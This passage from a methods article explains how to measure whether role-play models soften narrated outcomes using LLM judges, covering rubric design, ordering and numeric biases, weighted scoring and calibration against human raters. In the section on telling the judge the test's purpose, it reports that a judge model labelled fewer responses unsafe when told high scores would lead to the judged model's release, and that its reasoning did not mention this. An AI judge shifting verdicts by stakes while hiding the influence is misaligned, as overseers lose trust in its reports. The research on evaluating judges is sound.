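Suppose a judge model never uses level 5 and rates the death in the roof scene as a 4. The fair narrator's average falls from 3.96 to 3.66, because 30% of its tellings end in death. The softened model's average falls only from 3.45 to 3.35, because 10% of its tellings do. The measured softening, which is the gap between the two averages, shrinks by about two fifths, from 0.51 to 0.31. If the expected severity came from human ratings instead, the judge's failure to use level 5 would make the fair narrator look 0.30 too mild.

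Judges may not behave this way when they rate harm. In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, the top level usually meant high quality, and a judge that rarely gives the top score for quality may still rate a death as most severe. The word "fatal" also leaves little room for interpretation.

If level 5 of a financial scale is defined as "loses everything", a literal judge could give a bankrupt merchant a 4 because he still owns a coat. Defining it as "loses his home and savings and cannot pay his debts" gives the judge facts to check.

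### The order of levels and questions

A rubric with five described levels resembles a multiple-choice question, and judge models can pick a level because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models with ten orderings of the levels, in which every level appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On human-written stories, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 29% of the time and the first 14%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 26% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. On a severity scale that ends in death, Gemma's bias would raise the severity ratings and GPT-OSS-20B's would lower them.

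Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding a worked reference point at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third, which is some evidence that anchored scales help. Averaging over several random orderings also improved some judges' agreement with people, and three orderings gave those judges about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

Xu and colleagues also found that when one prompt asked for several ratings, a question's position affected its score. On the stories, moving a question from its best to its worst position changed the average score by 0.25 to 0.45 points, depending on the judge. The largest change for any question was 0.80, on news summaries. Those prompts asked four or six questions, so two questions might affect each other less. But the roof-jump gap is only 0.51, so using separate prompts for plausibility and severity is an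 easy precaution.

The numbers attached to the levels can also affect the judgment. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed scales so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", then subtracted the scores from 6 to convert them back. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict both times. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with its original verdicts was 90% when it repeated the original task and 65% after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Agreement was lower after the reversal than on a repeat in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

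This could be a particular problem for severity, because high scores in a rubric usually mean something good and here the highest score means death. Kim and colleagues tested only ratings of quality, so the risk is a guess. A simple remedy is to have the judge rate each outcome twice, once with death as 5 and once with death as 1, then convert the second score to the first scale and average the two. In their study, averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by at most 0.04.

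Evidence on the number of levels suggests using a short scale, and five levels is a sensible starting point. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared score ranges on six benchmarks and found the closest agreement with people on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on 0–10. Xu and colleagues mostly found less position bias with three or five levels than with two or nine. However, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) report in *JudgeMoE* that the best range varies by judge and dataset.

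### Averaging over the levels

A short scale forces different injuries into the same level. Probability-weighted scoring recovers some of the difference. Before a judge model writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. Instead of keeping only the most likely digit, a researcher multiplies each level by its probability and adds up the results:

score = Σ k × p(k)

Here k is a level and p(k) is the probability the model assigns to it. The probabilities in this example are made up.

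| Ending | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Most likely digit | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked bone in her foot | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 3 | 2.60 |
| Ankle broken in three places | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 | 3.40 |

Both endings get a 3 from the most likely digit, but the weighted scores are 0.80 apart. (These probabilities describe the judge's choice of digit, not how often such injuries happen, so they can't replace the plausibility weights.)

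*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether such differences are real by having four models judge pairs of chatbot responses. The weighted score picked the better response more accurately than the most likely digit in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each response separately from 1 to 9, the most likely digit was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs in one benchmark. The weighted scores picked the better response in 72% of those tied pairs, so the differences lost by using only the most likely digit did contain information. Liu and colleagues also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually did better.

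Written reasoning reduces the benefit, because after reasoning to a verdict, a model assigns nearly all the probability to one digit. In GPT-4o's separate scores, reasoning cut the spread of the distribution by more than half. Yet reasoning improved most judges' plausibility ratings in STRIVE, so dropping it could do more harm than good. As a compromise, the judge can reason and answer several times, with some randomness, and the scores can be averaged. This also works with models whose probabilities aren't available. Murugadoss and colleagues averaged 20 answers for each rating. In the study by Xu and colleagues, more randomness raised one model's correlation with human ratings of stories from 0.22 to 0.31, because averaging varied answers restored gradations.

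Weighted scores have a drawback at the ends of the scale, where uncertainty can only move a score toward the middle. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.70 to level 5 and 0.30 to level 4 for a death, the most likely digit is 5, which is correct, but the weighted score is 4.70.

### Should the judge know that the test is about softening?

A judge told that the test is meant to detect softened endings might mark fair endings as softened. No published study appears to have tested this, but other background information does change verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. In one case, a DeepSeek model labelled 33.1% of borderline responses unsafe under the neutral prompt, but 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would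 lead to the judged model's release. A keyword search found no mention of the added sentence in the model's written reasoning, so reading a judge's explanations may not reveal this kind of bias.

The safest approach is to leave softening out of the prompt and ask only how severe and how plausible the outcome is. For some tests, though, the prompt has to mention softening. *JANUS* (2026) measures how models slant facts to suit an institution's goal, and its judge's rubric lists softening a negative fact as one kind of slant. The judge saw the goal beside both neutral and slanted texts, so any effect of seeing the goal applied to both. This kind of control is more useful for comparing two role-play models than for showing that either is too mild.

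A researcher can measure the effect directly by rating the same 200 outcomes under four prompts:

1. A neutral prompt.
2. The neutral prompt again, to show how much scores vary by chance.
3. The neutral prompt plus "This test checks whether narrators make outcomes too mild."
4. The neutral prompt plus "This test checks whether narrators make outcomes too harsh."

The sample should include endings whose severity people have already agreed on, and scenes with nothing to soften, such as stepping off a kerb. If the third prompt lowers the severity scores and the fourth raises them, the judge is following the suggestion. If both move the scores the same way, the cause is probably the presence of an extra sentence rather than what it suggests. If the difference between two prompts typically varies by half a point across outcomes, 200 outcomes give the average shift to within about 0.07 points,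 enough to detect a bias much smaller than the roof-jump gap.

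## How can judge ratings be calibrated against human raters?

To calibrate a judge model, researchers have people rate a sample of the outcomes it has scored, measure how its scores differ from theirs, and adjust the rest of its scores accordingly. This works for errors that follow a pattern, such as scoring everything a point too low. It can't correct the scores of a judge that ranks outcomes in the wrong order, and the adjustment may be wrong for outcomes unlike the ones people rated.

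### 880 raters of depression

The most detailed test of severity ratings from text comes from psychiatry. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had language models read 189 interviews and estimate each participant's score on a questionnaire about eight depression symptoms, which the participants had already filled in themselves. Scores run from 0 to 24, and a score of 10 or more is a positive screen, which suggests that the person needs further assessment. By their own answers, 30% of the participants screened positive.

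Lin combined different choices a researcher can make when setting up a judge, producing 880 raters. Lin used 11 open models and five wordings of the request. A model read either the whole conversation or only the participant's side, and either rated the symptoms one by one or estimated the total. It answered in digits or letters, and Lin took either its most likely answer or a probability-weighted average.

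Total scores across the eight symptoms depended more on which model did the rating (30.0% of the variation) than on stable differences between the participants being rated (10.5%).

Many of the raters still ranked people fairly well. Lin measured ranking by the AUC, the probability that a rater scores a random person with a positive screen above a random person without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the median rater reached 0.75. But two raters with the same AUC could place their scores at very different points on the scale, as the typical set-ups of two models did.

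| Model | AUC | People flagged, out of 100 | Positive cases missed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 24 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 80 | 1 |

A rater's offset explained 91% of the variation in how many people it flagged. Near the middle of the range, a rater flagged 13 more people in every 100 for each extra point of over-rating. This is partly arithmetic, since raising every score pushes more people past the cutoff of 10. But the AUC, like a correlation, is unaffected by the offset, so a researcher who picks a judge by its AUC may get one that flags nearly everyone.

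Small changes to the setup had large effects. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points across the models, and by 85 points in the most affected model. Running a compressed copy of Qwen2.5 7B with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions.

### What 40 labelled cases repaired

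Lin then tested whether a few questionnaire scores could correct the raters. In each of 200 trials, Lin used 40 random participants as labelled cases and kept the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 on them. Lin then corrected those raters by one of five rules and tested them on the remaining participants.

| Rule | Chance that two raters disagree about a person | Correct decisions | Positive cases caught |
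|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40% | 61% | 83% |
| Subtract the average offset | 18% | 75% | 39% |
| Linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% |
| Logistic regression | 17% | 75% | 45% |
| Flag the same share as in the labelled cases | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Catch at least 80% of labelled positive cases | 27% | 68% | 78% |

Four of the rules were correct in 75% of decisions, but three of them missed more than half of the positive cases. Subtracting the offset missed the most, probably because the raters gave scores that were close together. Correcting the average still left many severe cases below 10.

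Matching the labelled share halved the disagreement between raters, but they still disagreed about one person in five. Using 80 labelled cases instead of 40 made no difference. Each rule in effect moves a rater's cut-off and almost never changes how it ranks people. In a test for softening, calibration could similarly correct how many endings a judge calls severe but not which ones.

Some corrections also transferred poorly. Lin applied the corrections unchanged to 86 new interviews, in which the virtual interviewer ran without a human operator and software produced the transcripts. Subtracting the old offset reduced the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, below the true share of 34%. The cut-offs that matched the labelled share did better, flagging 37%.

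Adding a model's ratings of everyone to the 40 questionnaire scores did not narrow the 95% interval for the share of positive cases. The interval was about 25 percentage points wide with the questionnaire scores alone and about 27 points wide with both.

These results may be too pessimistic for current judge models. The largest model tested had 21 billion parameters, and none of them wrote out reasoning before answering. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether people would have disagreed less. Lin planned the 40-case analysis only after seeing the main results.

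A study of fiction would lack the questionnaire, so it would have to use a panel of people as the reference. The judge's offset would then depend on who was on the panel, such as emergency doctors or fantasy players. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly notes that treating human judgment as the gold standard for clinical ratings is often a practical choice.

### Correcting an average

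A test for softening usually needs the average severity of a role-play model's endings, which is easier to correct than individual scores. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 endings and its average is 3.0. People rate 100 of them, chosen at random, and their average is 3.8, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 2.9. The judge rated those endings 0.9 lower on average than people did, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 3.0 + 0.9 = 3.9.

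The judge improves the estimate only if its errors vary less than the human scores do. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.87, as they do for severity in the roof scene, 100 human ratings alone give the average to within about 0.17. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected average is accurate to within about 0.11, which would otherwise take more than 200 human ratings.

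Subtracting a single offset also fails to correct a judge that compresses its scores into a narrow range. Suppose a judge's score is always 2 + 0.5 × the true severity. It would give the fair narrator in the roof scene an average of 3.98 and the softened model 3.73, which is half the true gap, and subtracting the same offset from both would not change that gap. With human ratings at several levels of severity, a researcher can estimate the 2 and the 0.5, then subtract the first from each judge score and divide by the second.

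A linear correction assumes that the relationship between judge ratings and human ratings is a straight line. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, points out that it can't remove a curved distortion, however many labels it uses. But a more flexible method needs more data. With 100 labelled examples, Morandi's linear method reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well as a neural network did.

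### Correcting a yes/no judge

When a judge only classifies outcomes as severe or not severe, researchers can use its error rates to correct its results, as epidemiologists have long done with imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Let θ be the true share of severe outcomes and p the share the judge calls severe. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of severe outcomes it correctly calls severe. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of other outcomes it correctly calls not severe. The judge's "severe" verdicts are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

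p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, if p is 0.30, q₁ is 0.6 and q₀ is 0.9, then θ = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. If 400 of 1,000 outcomes are severe, the judge correctly rates 240 of them as severe and wrongly rates 60 of the other 600 as severe. The total is 300, which matches p.

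The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates severe outcomes from the rest. The correction divides any error in p by J, so an error of 0.02 becomes 0.04 when J is 0.5 and 0.20 when J is 0.1. When J is 0, the judge labels outcomes "severe" equally often whether or not they are severe, and no correction can recover the true rate.

The error rates are themselves estimates, which adds uncertainty. With n outcomes scored by the judge, and human labels for m₁ severe and m₀ other outcomes, the variance is approximately:

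Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Suppose the judge in the example scores 1,000 outcomes and people label another 200, 80 of them as severe. The 95% interval for the share of severe outcomes runs from about 0.28 to 0.52. Using only the 200 human labels would give a narrower interval, from about 0.33 to 0.47.

A judge therefore has to be quite accurate before this correction saves any human work. By a formula from Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on severe and non-severe outcomes must be right more than about 85% of the time, even when half of the outcomes are severe. When only 5% are severe, it must be right about 96% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

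The correction extends to a five-level severity scale. The researcher estimates how often the judge assigns each level to outcomes that people put at level 1, then does the same for levels 2 to 5. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-level version in which the judge overused the middle levels. The judge put about 40 of 1,000 items at one end of the scale and 43 at the other, when the true figure for each was 50. Correction with 200 labelled items changed the estimates to 54 and 57. Each level needs enough labelled examples, so a researcher may have to merge rare levels.

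### When error rates differ between role-play models

The correction fails if a researcher measures the judge's error rates on one role-play model and applies them to another. Suppose models A and B both narrate severe outcomes 40% of the time. The judge detects 60% of B's severe outcomes but only 50% of A's, because A describes deaths in understated language. The judge's specificity is 0.9 for both models, so it calls 30% of B's outcomes severe and 26% of A's. Using B's error rates for both models gives the correct rate of 0.40 for B, but a rate of (0.26 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.32 for A. The correction doubles a false difference from 4 percentage points to 8, and A appears to soften its outcomes.

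*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Two judges marked the reasoning of two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning and only 75% of Gemma's. After correction with each judge's error rates on Qwen, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate than Qwen with that judge and 22 points less accurate with the other. Both estimates had the wrong sign, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

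Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference did better. This method refines the offset correction for averages by giving a poor judge less weight, and it uses human labels for each model. It correctly favoured Gemma, but estimated the difference at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

A statistical test for equal error rates isn't enough of a safeguard. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J between the two models, which were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still made Gemma look 6 to 9 points worse.

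### Agreeable judges

Some judges accept almost everything. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect student programs, then judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge asked whether endings are plausible could likewise look accurate while accepting most of the softened ones, if those were rare in the test set.

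Letting any four of the 14 judges veto an item reduced the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback to 2.8 percentage points, from 4.8 with a majority vote. The researchers calculated both figures after repairing missing verdicts.

Jain and colleagues also corrected the judges by regression, applying the equation from the yes/no correction to each pairing of writer and judge. The 14 × 14 pairings gave 196 observed shares of "valid" verdicts, from which they estimated 14 true shares and 28 judge error rates. They used human labels for some of the writers to constrain the estimates. The largest error was 15.8 points with no labelled writers; when five were labelled, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

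The improvement is smaller than it looks, because between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback was valid for five of the six labelled models. Even without judges, guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by only about 2.3 points. The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, which was false in Fiedler's biology example.

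### Rotating judges and shared errors

Another approach is to spread the work over several judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates five judges so that each scores every fifth text, which costs about as much as using one judge. Because every judge scores an equal share, the lenient ones offset the strict ones, and the average matches what the full panel would have given.

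Zhu and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. On MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, this happened in 51% of repetitions with a single randomly chosen judge, 33% with a random judge assigned to each text, and 20% with rotating judges.

The judges' strictness also changed with the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but among the harshest on MindEval, which scores simulated therapy sessions. Correcting a judge's ratings of narrated outcomes therefore requires an offset estimated on narrated outcomes, not chat answers.

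Rotating judges cancels the differences between them but leaves the error they share. Judge k's offset is b + dₖ, where b is the shared error and dₖ is that judge's departure from it. If three judges have offsets of −0.7, −0.5 and −0.3, averaging cancels the departures and leaves b = −0.5. Only a comparison with something outside the panel, such as human ratings or injury records, can reveal b.

Shared errors can be large. In Jain and colleagues' study, all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no vote could have caught it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges predicted how people would split on language questions only about as well as two to four human labels did.

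### A validation set for narrated outcomes

A validation set is a collection of outcomes that both people and the judge have rated. For a test of softening, the set should cover every level of severity. If 5% of outcomes are severe, a random sample of 200 contains about ten severe ones. A sensitivity of 0.6 measured on those ten has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.90. With 60 severe outcomes, the interval is about 0.48 to 0.72.

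Researchers don't know the true severity levels in advance, but they can group outcomes by the judge's provisional scores and have people rate a sample from each group. They then have to weight each rating by the number of outcomes it represents. If the judge scored 800 outcomes as mild and people rate 40 of them, each rating represents 20 outcomes. One missed death among the 40 would therefore count as 20, so the mild group needs extra ratings. Deaths described in understated language are also likely to end up in that group.

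At least three people should rate each outcome, independently and without seeing the judge's score or the role-play model's name. The same people should rate every role-play model's outcomes, because otherwise a difference between panels could look like a difference between models. Three may be too few when people disagree a lot. Omar and colleagues found six borderline cases in which a judge failed their test against panels of three but passed against panels of ten.

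They recommend at least 100 items, because a judge that passes with 300 items usually also passes with about 100. Measuring an offset takes more items. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, 200 outcomes from each of two role-play models would be enough to estimate the difference between the judge's offsets for the two models to within about 0.2 points. That is precise enough for the roof-jump gap of 0.51 points, though uneven weights would widen the margin of error. Three people rating all 400 outcomes would produce 1,200 ratings, which would take about 20 hours in total at a minute each.

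The researcher should check the judge separately for each role-play model and report its offset at each level of severity, along with its sensitivity and specificity if the test uses yes/no verdicts. The researcher should also fit the correction on half of the labelled outcomes and test it on the other half. If the corrected scores still differ from the human ratings by a few tenths of a point, the test can't support a claim about softening of that size.

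A new role-play model requires new human ratings, because its outcomes may mislead the judge in new ways. When only the judge changes, the researcher can keep the human ratings but must have the new judge rate the whole set. Lin recommends treating any change of model, numerical precision, software or wording as a new instrument. If the researcher used the validation set to choose the new judge or improve its prompt, the final check needs new human ratings of outcomes not used in those choices.
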